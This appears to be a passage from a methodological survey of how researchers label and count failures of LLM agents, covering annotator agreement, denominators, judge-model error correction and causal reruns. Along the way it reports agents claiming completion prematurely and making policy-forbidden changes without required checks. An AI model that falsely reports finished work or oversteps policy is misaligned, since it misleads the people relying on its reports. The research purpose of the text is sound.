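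These results matter for counting skipped checks. Qi and colleagues also sorted the errors into finer subtypes, two of which are close to skipped checks: "missing assumption check", which made up 14.5% of the critical errors on τ²-bench, and "no verification", which made up 9.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The agreement figures cover only the broader labels. Annotators who disagree this much about the phase of work probably disagree at least as much about the subtypes within it.

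The SWE-Bench Pro figures cover only the 86 runs that the researchers kept. They dropped the other 24, on which no two people chose the same step. Including those runs would lower the share of agreeing pairs from 66.7% to about 52%.

In a pilot study by the same researchers, three computer science undergraduates marked every error in 50 failed runs, not just the critical one. Fleiss' kappa was 0.538, even though they had to cite specific evidence for each error. They then decided whether the agent had later repaired each error, still relied on it, or left it without consequences, and kappa fell to 0.378. The protocol counted a label only if all three annotators gave it independently, yet the published counts assign one of these three states to all 331 non-critical errors. With a kappa of 0.378, the annotators must have settled many cases some other way. The finding that agents repaired 61.9%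 of these errors is therefore less certain than it looks.

The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* had full logs, including all of each agent's inputs. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. Because this made the final labels unanimous, only the first-round figures measure independent agreement.

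### Models as annotators

Two models can disagree as much as two people. In *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled failures in six kinds of task, and a human expert settled conflicts over the important ones. The table shows how well the two models agreed on the failure mode before the expert intervened.

| Task | Cohen's kappa | Failure modes | Average steps per run |
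| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web shopping | 0.641 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Science experiments | 0.525 | 15 | 82.9 |
| Group travel planning | 0.433 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Household tasks | 0.403 | 9 | 44.2 |
| Text adventure games | 0.297 | 6 | 95.8 |
| Grid navigation | 0.230 | 9 | 106.8 |

Both models revised the same draft, written by a rule-based program, which made agreement more likely. So did limiting the comparison to failures that both models marked as central to the outcome and placed in largely the same steps.

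The researchers attribute the two lowest kappas to more complex taxonomies. The number of modes doesn't explain them, since the science experiments have the most modes and the second-highest kappa. Overlapping definitions are a likelier cause, at least in the text adventures. There, "loop" covers repeating the same action in the same room without progress, and "feedback blindness" covers repeating an action after the game has rejected it. An agent that keeps pushing a locked door fits both.

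Agreement between a person and a model can be lower still. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to label 947,383 steps with the kinds of behaviour they contained, such as planning, retrieving information or executing. One person labelled 56 of the steps as a check. Kappa was 0.30 over all the decisions, 0.43 for retrieval, 0.11 for grounding, 0.00 for memory and −0.16 for evaluation.

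Evaluation is the group whose name is closest to checking. The person found it in seven of the 56 steps and the model in nine, and a kappa of −0.16 means they never chose the same step. For memory, the person marked 13 steps and the model none. The sample is small, and a second person might have disagreed with the first. Still, the results suggest that "the agent checks something here" is hard to label consistently step by step, even though it sounds simple.

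### Reviewing a draft

Many teams save time by having a model or one annotator draft the labels and asking others to review them. The agreement they report then reflects how reviewers judged the drafts, not whether annotators working independently would choose the same labels. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in microservices, which are cloud applications built from many small programs. One annotator drafted the labels with help from an algorithm or a language model. Two reviewers independently accepted or rejected each draft, and a senior author settled disagreements.

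| What the reviewers judged | Drafts | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maps of how a fault spread between services | 500 | 97.4% | 0.59 |
| Labels for the purpose of an agent's query | 1,000 | 98% | 0.73 |
| Failure-mode labels | 180 | 97.2% | 0.53 |

This is the rare-label effect in real data, with "reject" as the rare label. One reviewer accepted 96.8% of the maps and the other accepted 96.6%. Those rates and the raw agreement imply that both reviewers rejected the same ten maps and that 13 others were each rejected by just one reviewer.

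A kappa of 0.53 with 97.2% agreement on 180 failure-mode labels means that the reviewers both rejected three labels and split on five. After the senior author's decisions, 95.6% of the original labels stood, so eight were rejected. The senior author must therefore have sided with the reviewer who rejected the label in all five disputes. The reviewers accepted a wrong label in five of their 16 judgments on these eight. The number of wrong labels that both reviewers accepted is unknown.

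When reviewers judge labels drafted by a model, kappa measures whether they accept the same drafts, not whether they would have written the same labels themselves. It also doesn't detect labels missing from the draft. If the draft for the order run marks only the early stop in step 7, two reviewers who judge only that label will both accept it and agree perfectly, while the unchecked cancellation in step 6 stays unlabelled. Reviewers need an explicit instruction to look for missing labels, and researchers should separately count any labels the reviewers add.

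Drafts can also raise agreement when annotators are free to ignore them. In Qi and colleagues' study, for example, annotators first saw which step each of three models had chosen as critical. On τ²-bench, the final label matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's proposal in 76.8% of runs, Claude Opus 4.6's in 64.5% and GPT-5.4's in 53.2%. On the coding runs, no model matched more than 55.8%. The researchers observe that no single model consistently determined the labels, but the proposals gave all three annotators the same shortlist of at most three steps. Two people picking at random from that shortlist would agree at least a third of the time, while two people picking at random from the whole run would almost never agree. The kappa of 0.91 corrects only for the chance agreement expected when picking from the whole run. The researchers could have measured the proposals' effect by having some annotators label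 a sample without them.

### Disagreement as information

Researchers usually treat disagreement as error and remove it by discussion or majority vote. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that much of it is legitimate, because a failed run often has several reasonable explanations. In one of their examples, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first and blames an early step, while another considers it acceptable to start by writing code and blames a later step.

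In one study, three hired experts with at least five years' experience in AI labeled every step of 289 failed runs. They gave a reason for each step they flagged and described what the agent should have done instead. They received no guidance on which strategy counted as correct. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%.

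These shares look worse than a kappa would because they leave out the steps that nobody flagged. The annotators in the second table above agree on 94 runs out of 100, but on only four of the ten runs that at least one of them flagged. The gap between 16.2% and 56.1% is still too large to dismiss as carelessness, since the experts spent about 346 hours on the work and gave reasons for their choices.

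The opposing view is that a good codebook, with written rules for doubtful cases, should settle such disputes. Barke and colleagues use their checklist this way, and Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work. For each type of fault, Lu and colleagues' codebook lists the queries that would have confirmed the diagnosis, so an annotator can check whether the agent made them. Two of the researchers independently recoded 154 failed runs with it and assigned the same set of codes to 144 (93.5%). This is a demanding test because a single differing code counts as a mismatch. But the two had written the codebook themselves, and newcomers might do worse.

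The experts hired by In and colleagues had no codebook, so their disagreement doesn't show that a codebook would fail. But a codebook often settles a dispute by choosing a convention. For example, when one agent makes something up and another agent assigned to check it lets it pass, the rules in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* mark the failed check as the decisive step, because the system could still have recovered until then. Another team could reasonably mark the original fabrication instead. Annotators would then agree well within each team but poorly across teams, much as Who&When and AgentRx mark different steps in the same Magentic-One run.

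Some disagreements come from missing evidence and can be resolved only with better logs, not a better codebook. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* examined the 184 runs in Who&When, whose logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. It concluded that in at least 21% of the runs, nobody could reliably identify the cause of the failure from those logs.

For unverified actions, a codebook can settle most disputes by listing which sources establish which facts. Disputes about premature termination are harder to settle because the label depends on what the user asked for. Suppose the customer in the order run had asked the agent to cancel "everything I'm still waiting for", and order B has shipped but not arrived. One annotator might say the agent stopped with B unresolved, while another might say B was past cancelling and the agent missed only D. Both can apply the definition of premature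 termination correctly and still disagree, because the request is ambiguous. The split vote is useful information about the task, and a majority vote would hide it.

In and colleagues therefore keep all the labels and rank the steps by how many experts flagged them, so that a developer can start with those that all three flagged. They also had each language model identify the faulty steps three times, and scored how well the models' rankings matched the experts'. On the long Magentic-One runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. The researchers conclude that models seemed to perform poorly in earlier studies because those studies accepted only one answer. That may be part of the explanation, but a ranking score also gives credit for near misses, unlike exact-step accuracy, so the two kinds of result can't be compared directly.

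### When annotators agree on a wrong label

High agreement shows that annotators apply a definition in the same way, but they can all be wrong for the same reason. Three careful people who read only the log of the order run, which never mentions order D, might all decide that step 7 is not a premature termination. Their kappa would be perfect even though the shop's database would show that they were wrong.

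The Who&When annotators discussed their uncertain labels until they agreed. But in most of the runs that a content filter had cut off, they still blamed an agent other than the one whose request the filter had rejected, probably because nobody had searched the raw logs for the filter's message.

Agreement also doesn't measure whether the labelled step caused the failure. Shen and colleagues tested human-labelled steps by restarting runs and found that half of the steps had not lowered the agent's chance of success. A second annotator who chose the same steps would have raised the kappa without making the labels more accurate.

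## From labels to frequencies

Once annotators have labelled a set of logs, they can count the labels and report how often agents skip checks or stop early. This percentage can mislead even if every label is correct, because it depends on what the researchers divide by and which runs they collected. If a judge model did the labelling, its mistakes also shift the count.

### Choosing the denominator

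Suppose the shop has logs of 1,000 runs, and in 80 of them the agent cancelled an order without checking its status. Only 400 of the runs include a cancellation at all. The agent failed in 200 runs, and 30 of those contain an unchecked cancellation. Annotators gave the 1,000 runs 500 labels of all kinds, and no run has the same label twice. The rate of unchecked cancellations could then be any of these:

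| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All labels | 80 / 500 | 16% |
| All runs | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Failed runs | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Runs where a check was possible | 80 / 400 | 20% |

The 20% is the best measure of how careful the agent is. The 8% is a rate over all runs, so it would fall if more customers wrote in to ask about opening hours, though the agent would be no more careful. An agent that often gives up before cancelling anything would also have a low rate over all runs.

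Few studies report the last kind of rate, because it requires knowing where a check was possible. Lin and colleagues did, by counting early actions only among runs in which the agent attempted a single action. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by all runs. It defines five rules for the retail tasks of τ²-bench. For example, an order's status must permit the operation, and a refund must go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. Agents broke at least one rule in 21 of 265 successful runs (7.9%) and 19 of 94 failed ones (20.2%). A run counts as satisfying any rule it never triggers, so a run without a refund satisfies the refund rule. The rates may be considerably higher among runs where the rules applied.

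The gap between failed and successful runs might also have been smaller if the rules had come from successful runs. Huang and colleagues fixed the definitions before counting, but they got the idea for the rules by inspecting failures.

Similarly, a tight budget lowers the rate of premature termination over all runs, because runs that hit the limit end before the agent can stop early.

### What MAST's percentages are shares of

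The current version of the MAST paper gives 6.2% for premature termination, 8.2% for no or incomplete verification and 9.1% for incorrect verification. These are shares of labels, not of runs. The figures for the 14 modes add up to 100%, and because a run can have several labels, shares of runs would do so only by coincidence. An earlier version also describes the two verification modes together as a share "of all observed failures".

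The caption in that earlier version is easier to misread because it describes the percentages as how often each mode appeared in the traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST to classify its own agents' failures, lists 6.2%, 8.2% and 9.1% as prevalence rates "across our trajectories". These match MAST's figures to the decimal, so they probably come from the MAST paper rather than the study's own logs.

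Multiplying a share of labels by the average number of labels per run converts it to a share of runs. Cemri and colleagues give enough detail to do this for 400 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. Each system ran 100 times with each of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b.

| | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | All 400 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
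| Labels per run | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Premature termination, % of runs | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 | 24.8 |
| Premature termination, % of labels | 0.3 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| No or incomplete verification, % of runs | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 | 47.3 |
| No or incomplete verification, % of labels | 5.5 | 23.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

Premature termination makes up about one label in 20 but occurs in a quarter of the runs. It accounts for 6.2% of the labels in MAST's whole collection, which would mean that 29% of runs ended too early if the collection averaged 4.7 labels per run. The small set of runs that experts labelled to test o1 averaged about 2.2 labels per run, and at that rate the figure would be 14%.

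Shares of labels can also rank systems in the wrong order. Verification faults make up 23.9% of the labels for MetaGPT with Qwen and 8.4% for ChatDev with CodeLlama. But they occur in 67% of the runs of ChatDev with CodeLlama and only 51% of the runs of MetaGPT with Qwen. ChatDev with CodeLlama has the lower share of labels because its runs have so many other faults. Runs with many faults also dominate any pooled share of labels. The CodeLlama runs are half of the 400 but supply 73% of the labels.

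### Three versions of the same percentages

The MAST figures have changed with each version of the paper. The workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four groups. The first full version had 14 modes in three groups, and Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing*, a summary for practitioners, describes the groups as roughly equal. Verification and stopping together would therefore have made up about a third of the labels. Their share was much lower in the next version:

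| | Second full version | Current version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories | More than 200 | 1,642 |
| Premature termination | 7.82% | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | 6.82% | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 6.66% | 9.1% |
| All three | 21.30% | 23.5% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 11.65% | 6.8% |

The main reason is probably that the collection changed. The first full version covered five systems, and the second added Magentic-One and OpenManus. The current collection is about eight times as large as the second. Each addition changed the mix of systems, models and tasks. The labelling also changed, because o1 labelled the logs that people had not.

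The percentages must add up to 100%, so when one mode's share falls, the combined share of the others rises. The share for failing to ask for clarification dropped by almost five points between the second and current versions, so the rise in incorrect verification from 6.66% to 9.1% doesn't show that agents verified their work less well.

Later papers quote different versions of the figures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026) gives 21.30% for the verification group, while Elina, in *Maat* (September 2026), gives 23.5%. Both numbers are copied correctly, but a reader who compared the two papers might think that verification had got worse between June and September.

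### How much the system matters

With Qwen as the model, the o1 judge found premature termination in 1 of 100 ChatDev runs and 47 of 100 MetaGPT runs. ChatDev rarely stopped too early because it mostly kept going for too long, not because it was better at ending its work. The judge labelled 94 ChatDev runs and 3 MetaGPT runs as unaware of termination conditions, and found repeated steps in 96 ChatDev runs and 35 MetaGPT runs.

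MetaGPT also had more verification faults than ChatDev in a separate comparison with GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues suggest this is because ChatDev has dedicated testing and reviewing phases. But with CodeLlama, the two stopped early in nearly the same number of runs (25 and 26), and ChatDev had more verification faults. A rate measured for a framework with one model may therefore not hold with another.

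A pooled rate therefore depends on how many runs of each system the researchers happened to collect. With equal numbers of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs on Qwen, 24% end too early. With three ChatDev runs for every MetaGPT run, the figure would be 12.5%, and with the proportions reversed it would be 35.5%. Reporting a separate rate for each combination of system and model avoids this.

Label counts also vary with the task. Cemri and colleagues ran the same system, AG2 with GPT-4o, on three benchmarks and counted labels per run. Verification faults rose from 0.37 per run on school mathematics problems (GSM) to 0.60 on general knowledge questions (MMLU) and 0.67 on olympiad problems. These figures are not percentages of runs, since one run can add more than one label to a group. The same table lists 1.33 faults between agents per run on GSM, more than on either of the other benchmarks, but the accompanying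 text describes these faults as much rarer on GSM, so either the table or the text must be wrong.

### When each run gets only one label

Because *CLI-Universe* gives each failed run a single label, its percentages are shares of failed runs. The verification class, which includes early stopping, accounts for 47% to 60% of failures in four leading models, compared with 27% in the study's own 32-billion-parameter model. The models therefore appear to differ greatly in how well they check their work.

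Much of the gap between the smaller model and the leading models disappears when verification failures are counted as a share of all runs. The 32-billion-parameter model failed 66.6% of its attempts at the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, and verification was the main cause of 27% of those failures, or about 18% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of one of the four leading models, failed 42.2% of its attempts. At that failure rate, the leading models' 47% to 60% of failures would be 20% to 25% of runs. The smaller model's 27% is low mainly because it fails so often for other reasons.

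Allowing only one label also hides most early stops. For Claude Opus 4.6, weak verification accounts for 36% of failures and no or incorrect verification for 20%. The verification class, which also includes premature termination, totals at most 60%, so premature termination accounts for at most 4%. The same calculation for GPT-5.3-Codex gives at most 3%. Sandha and colleagues, who allowed several labels per run on a later release of the same benchmark, found that about a third of each model's failed runs ended with a premature claim of completion. They tested different models and used a broader category, but the single-label rule probably explains much of the gap.

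### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge model flags some runs that have the fault and some that don't. If *p* is the true share of runs with the fault, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity, the share of runs that it flags is

*q* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

The first term is the correct flags and the second the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

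Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem.

To apply it to MAST's annotator, we need its specificity, which can be worked out from the other scores. With worked examples in its prompt, o1 had an accuracy of 0.94, a precision of 0.833 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.77. Let *x* be the share of decisions in which the fault was really present:

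1. The judge catches 0.77*x* and misses 0.23*x*.
2. A precision of 0.833 means one false alarm for every five correct flags, so the false alarms are about 0.154*x*.
3. The errors, 0.23*x* + 0.154*x*, must add up to 6% of the decisions, so *x* is about 0.156.
4. The false alarms are therefore 2.4% of all decisions, or 2.9% of the 84.4% in which the fault was absent. The specificity is about 0.97.

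The correction then gives the following rates:

| Share of runs flagged | Corrected share |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | Below zero |
| 3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 29.9% |
| 47% | 59.5% |

The two kinds of error cancel out at about 11%. Below that, the judge reports too many faults, and above it too few. If the judge flags a fault in 3% of runs, nearly all of those flags could be false alarms. The corrected rate for 1% is negative, which is impossible, so people usually replace it with zero. It is negative because the judge flagged fewer runs than its false alarms alone should have produced, due to either chance or an inaccurate estimate of specificity. For the two Qwen systems, the correction widens the gap in early stopping, changing the rates from 1% and 47% to roughly zero and 60%.

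The formula works only on shares of runs, so it would give a meaningless result for MAST's 6.2%, which is a share of labels.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rate on every mode and every system, since the published scores pool all 14 modes. That is unlikely. Mohammadi's step judge caught every planted skipped check but only 18% of planted unsupported claims. Error rates can also differ between test data and real runs. The same judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of 13 real ones. Suppose it flags 10% of runs for early stopping and raises no false alarms. The corrected rate would be 11% using its catch rate on planted stops and 22% using its catch rate on real ones.

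### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The judge's error rates are also estimates, and for MAST they come from very few logs. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cemri and colleagues tested o1 on the third round of human labelling, which covered five trajectories. With 14 modes each, that makes 70 decisions. About 11 of those would be real faults, and about two of the other 59 would be false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is therefore 0.4% to 12%. If the true rate were 12%, a judge could flag 10% of runs even if none of them had the fault.

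An approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate adds up the three sources of uncertainty:

Var(*p*) ≈ [ *q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*₀ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *N* is the number of runs the judge labelled, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of faulty and clean cases in the test of the judge. Suppose o1 flags 10% of 1,000 runs. With *n*₁ = 11 and *n*₀ = 59, the corrected rate is 9.6%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 16%. If o1 labelled 10,000 runs, the interval would still be 3.5% to 15.8%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small test, so a larger test would narrow the interval much more than a larger set of runs.

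With only two false alarms, even this formula is rough. A safer method is the bootstrap, which resamples both datasets with replacement thousands of times, applies the correction each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If agents attempted each task several times, the program should draw whole tasks rather than single runs. An agent that stops early on a task once will often do so again, so three runs of the same task give less information than three runs of different tasks. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, the 174 runs of the original model in Sandha and colleagues' study would give as much information as 87 independent runs. The 95% interval around its 14.4% rate of premature termination would widen from roughly 9%–20% to 7%–22%.

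### Adding a small human sample

Newer methods avoid the assumption that error rates carry over from one set of logs to another. People label a random sample of the same runs whose fault rate the researchers want to know, and the judge labels both that sample and all the rest. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general version in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. For a simple rate, the estimate is

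rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

The term in brackets corrects for chance differences between the sample and the other runs. If the judge flags a larger share of runs in the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains a larger share of faulty runs, and the term lowers the estimate. The weight λ is 1 in the basic version. In a later refinement, the researchers choose λ from the data, so that a poor judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

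Suppose the judge flags 10% of 2,000 runs. In a further 200 runs, drawn at random from the same pool, people find the fault in 18 (9%) and the judge flags 21 (10.5%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 9% + (10% − 10.5%) = 8.5%. The width of the interval depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. If both flagged 15 of the 200 runs, only the people flagged 3, and only the judge flagged 6, the 95% interval is 5.3% to 11.7%, compared with 5.0% to 13.0% from the human labels alone. Adding the judge's 2,200 labels therefore makes the interval about a fifth narrower.

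If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two cases. People can instead review more of the runs the judge flags and a separate sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose the judge flags 10% of runs, and people confirm the fault in 75 of 100 flagged runs and find it in 2 of 100 unflagged ones. The estimated rate is then 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.3%. Faults the judge missed account for almost a fifth of that rate, so reviewing only the flagged runs would underestimate it.

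All these methods correct the judge toward the human labels, so any mistake in those labels, such as overlooking order D because it never appears in the log, stays in the result.

### Which runs end up in the count

Correcting the labels cannot account for runs that the annotators never saw. Zhao and colleagues attributed 34% of failed runs to skipped checks, but that figure excludes the 1,197 runs that ended abnormally. If those runs also counted as failures and none of them failed because of a skipped check, the share would be 17%.

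Sandha and colleagues dropped the 30 tasks that every run had passed, so their rates cover only the harder part of the benchmark. Premature termination should be rare on the dropped tasks. If it never occurred there, the original model's rate over the whole benchmark would be about 9.5% instead of 14.4%.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) goes further and labels only runs in which agents deliberated over several rounds and ended with a wrong answer. This selection suits the paper's purpose of tracing how failures spread through a discussion, but the researchers acknowledge that it misses problems in correct runs. Frequencies from such a study don't measure how often agents communicate badly overall.

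Researchers may also be unable to label some of the logs they have. For *PrefixGuard*, AI agents reviewed 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks. One of their labels, "unresolved exit", is close to premature termination. It covers runs that the agent ended by submitting, declaring completion, giving up or handing over while a specific issue was still open, and excludes automatic cut-offs.

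| Benchmark | Failed runs available | Reviewed | Unresolved exit | Could not be assessed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | 365 | 125 | 83 | 24 |
| TerminalBench | 2,318 | 125 | 20 | 23 |
| SkillsBench | 794 | 125 | 6 | 87 |
| WebArena | 469 | 125 | 51 | 13 |
| Total | 3,946 | 500 | 160 | 147 |

The unweighted rate is 160 out of 500, or 32%. τ²-bench, which has by far the highest rate, supplied a quarter of the sample but only 9% of the available failures. Weighting each benchmark by its number of failed runs lowers the overall rate to 21%.

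This estimate still counts the 147 runs that the reviewers could not assess as having no unresolved exit. Excluding those runs raises the weighted rate to 28%, assuming they resemble the other runs from the same benchmark. If all of them had unresolved exits, the rate would be 49%. For SkillsBench alone, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 74%, so we can learn almost nothing from the sample about early stopping there. Huang and colleagues present their counts as describing only the sampled runs, and the data don't support broader claims.

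Excluding runs after the experiment can reverse a result. Elina tested a program that checks each hand-off between agents against a written contract and halts the run if it finds a violation. The first version of the paper reported higher scores in all six simulated workflows, but the scoring for three counted any early halt as a caught defect. Elina then reviewed all 94 halts by hand and found that 35 were false alarms.

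The corrected results depend on how the halts that Elina could not trace to a verified defect are scored. Excluding them leaves 135 of 174 pairs of runs with and without the program, and the program improves scores in five of the six workflows. If they count as failed work, the program lowers scores in four. In the hospital workflow, the program's effect is +11.1% on the nine remaining pairs and −60.8% on all 25. The remaining pairs are those where the program worked as intended, so the first figure is not evidence of how well it would do in use.

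Finally, many of the logs come from old models. About three quarters of the WebArena runs that Huang and colleagues collected date from 2023, and MAST's logs come from models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama-7b. Rates from such logs may be poor estimates for current agents. On ChatDev, replacing CodeLlama with Qwen reduced premature termination from 25 runs in 100 to 1, while the number of runs that went on too long fell only from 97 to 94.

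## Whether the missed check caused the failure

The share of failed runs that contain a skipped check doesn't show how many of those runs failed because of the skipped check, even if researchers correct the share carefully. The order run has an unchecked cancellation in its log, but it would still have failed if the agent had looked up C, because order D was open. Agents also skip checks in successful runs. To call a skipped check a cause, researchers need evidence of what would have happened if the agent had made the check. They get this by comparing failed runs with successful ones, or by changing the suspected step and running the agent again.

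### The same labels in successful runs

In the MAST analysis described earlier, Cemri and colleagues hid the outcome of each run from the o1 judge. Their published percentages fit 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 successes and 18 failures for MetaGPT. That gives these counts:

| Mode | ChatDev: 10 successes | ChatDev: 20 failures | MetaGPT: 12 successes | MetaGPT: 18 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
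| No or incomplete verification | 1 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 2 (16.7%) | 1 (5.6%) |
| Incorrect verification | 2 (20%) | 5 (25%) | 2 (16.7%) | 5 (27.8%) |
| Premature termination | 0 | 1 (5%) | 0 | 1 (5.6%) |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 2 (10%) | 0 | 2 (11.1%) |

MetaGPT skipped verification in two failed runs and one successful run. Both premature terminations are in failed runs, but if those two labels were assigned at random among the 60 runs, both would land on failed runs 40% of the time, because 38 of the 60 failed. The judge's estimated specificity of 0.97 implies one or two false alarms per mode in 60 runs, so both premature termination labels could be mistakes.

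Cemri and colleagues conclude that some failure modes are more "fatal" than others. They say that unawareness of termination conditions and withheld information are likely to derail a task, while verification faults are non-fatal. The counts are too small to support either claim. All four "unaware" labels would fall on failed runs by chance about 15% of the time, and we should expect a few such patterns across 14 modes.

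If the grader tests every requirement, a run that ends with one unmet can't succeed, so the premature termination label is absent from successful runs partly by definition. A run can skip a check and still succeed, so the frequency of skipped checks in successful runs is evidence about whether skipping them causes failure.

Larger samples show that this frequency varies a lot. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a program that checks agents' actions against a written policy. In that paper, near misses (changes made in passing runs without a required read) were 33.8% of the changes for GPT-5.4, 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) counted policy violations of all kinds and found them in 10 of 189 successful runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Another model had violations in 17 of 98 passing runs on the same kind of task. On AgentDojo, a security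 benchmark for agents that use tools such as online banking, the figure was 71 of 570.

The airline figure is low partly because a forbidden change often leaves the database in the wrong state, which also fails the task. When the grader already fails most runs that contain violations, comparing passed and failed runs mainly reflects how the grader scores them.

### Hard tasks produce both

A hard task can make an agent both skip checks and fail, even if the skipped checks didn't cause the failure. Task difficulty also affected earlier findings about run length. Those studies found that failed coding runs are longer than successful ones, but this was because harder tasks produce both longer runs and more failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents and found that, within tasks only some of them solved, the successful agents took more steps. Zhao and colleagues summarise the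 same research as showing that gathering context and validating work distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

Even that comparison is between different agents, and the better agents may simply check more. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task also removes this problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses such comparisons to test how much of a failure detector's accuracy comes from identifying which tasks are hard.

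Comparing an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task excludes most of the data, because many agents always pass or always fail a given task. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% of model–task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. Shen and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 150 coding tasks. It passed 77 tasks every time, failed 28 every time, and passed only 21 between two and six times.

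### Comparing failed and successful debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares many more runs than MAST does. Its runs are debates in which several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise over up to five rounds. The researchers had a language model list the errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. They compared these with 2,277 failed debates from the same six datasets, weighted to the same mix of datasets.

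| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Faulty agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Faulty coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Faulty use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus (a type of faulty agreement) | 20% | 71% |

Faulty use of tools or evidence, the category closest to a skipped check, is equally common in successes and failures. Premature consensus, where agents settle on an answer too early, is the category closest to early stopping and is 3.5 times as common in failures. The researchers conclude that success depends on whether agents recover from their mistakes, not on whether they make them.

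Only the successful debates were annotated blind to the outcome, though. The prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure and asked for three to eight labels per debate, while the prompt for successful ones allowed an empty list. Communication errors were more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). The researchers attribute this to the difference in prompts, so they interpret only large gaps.

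A second experiment in the same study suggests that even the large gaps are unreliable. To train a model that warns of coming errors, the researchers picked 152 questions with one correct and one incorrect debate each, and labelled all 304 debates using a single prompt that did not reveal the outcome. This labelling identified premature consensus in 134 debates, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect ones. The other two labels, for failing to recover after a disagreement or after an agent had no answer, were also about evenly split.

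The second experiment used the same prompt for both groups, matched the questions, and defined the labels more strictly. The definition of failed recovery had to change because it referred to the correct final answer, which an annotator who doesn't know the outcome can't use. The labels are also somewhat noisy, since two labelling runs for premature consensus agreed on 81.2% of debates (kappa = 0.62). It is unclear how much each change contributed to shrinking the gap, but a 3.5-fold gap that mostly disappears in matched pairs is poor evidence that premature consensus causes failure.

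The study's strongest causal result comes from running the same questions with and without retrieval, using two sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence. Retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The comparison of labels had not suggested that access to evidence mattered so much.

### Repairing the step and rerunning

Researchers can apply the same logic to a single step. *DoVer* (2025) treats a label as a hypothesis to test. It keeps everything before the suspected step, edits the message or plan at that step, and reruns the rest to see whether the outcome changes.

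A changed outcome after a repair isn't enough to show that the missed check caused the failure, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent benefit of repair is luck. They ran three multi-agent systems once each on 200 web tasks and kept the 536 runs that failed. Their software records every model reply and tool result, so it can restart a system, feed it the recorded replies up to a chosen point, and let it run live from there.

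The proposed repair uses rules and a judge model to look for four kinds of symptom, stopping at the first sufficiently suspicious step. The system then retries that step with a note describing the symptom and the evidence. The comparison methods either redo a different step with a general instruction to check it, or restart the whole task.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
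| Redo the suspicious step, with the symptom described | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |
| Start again with no guidance | 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
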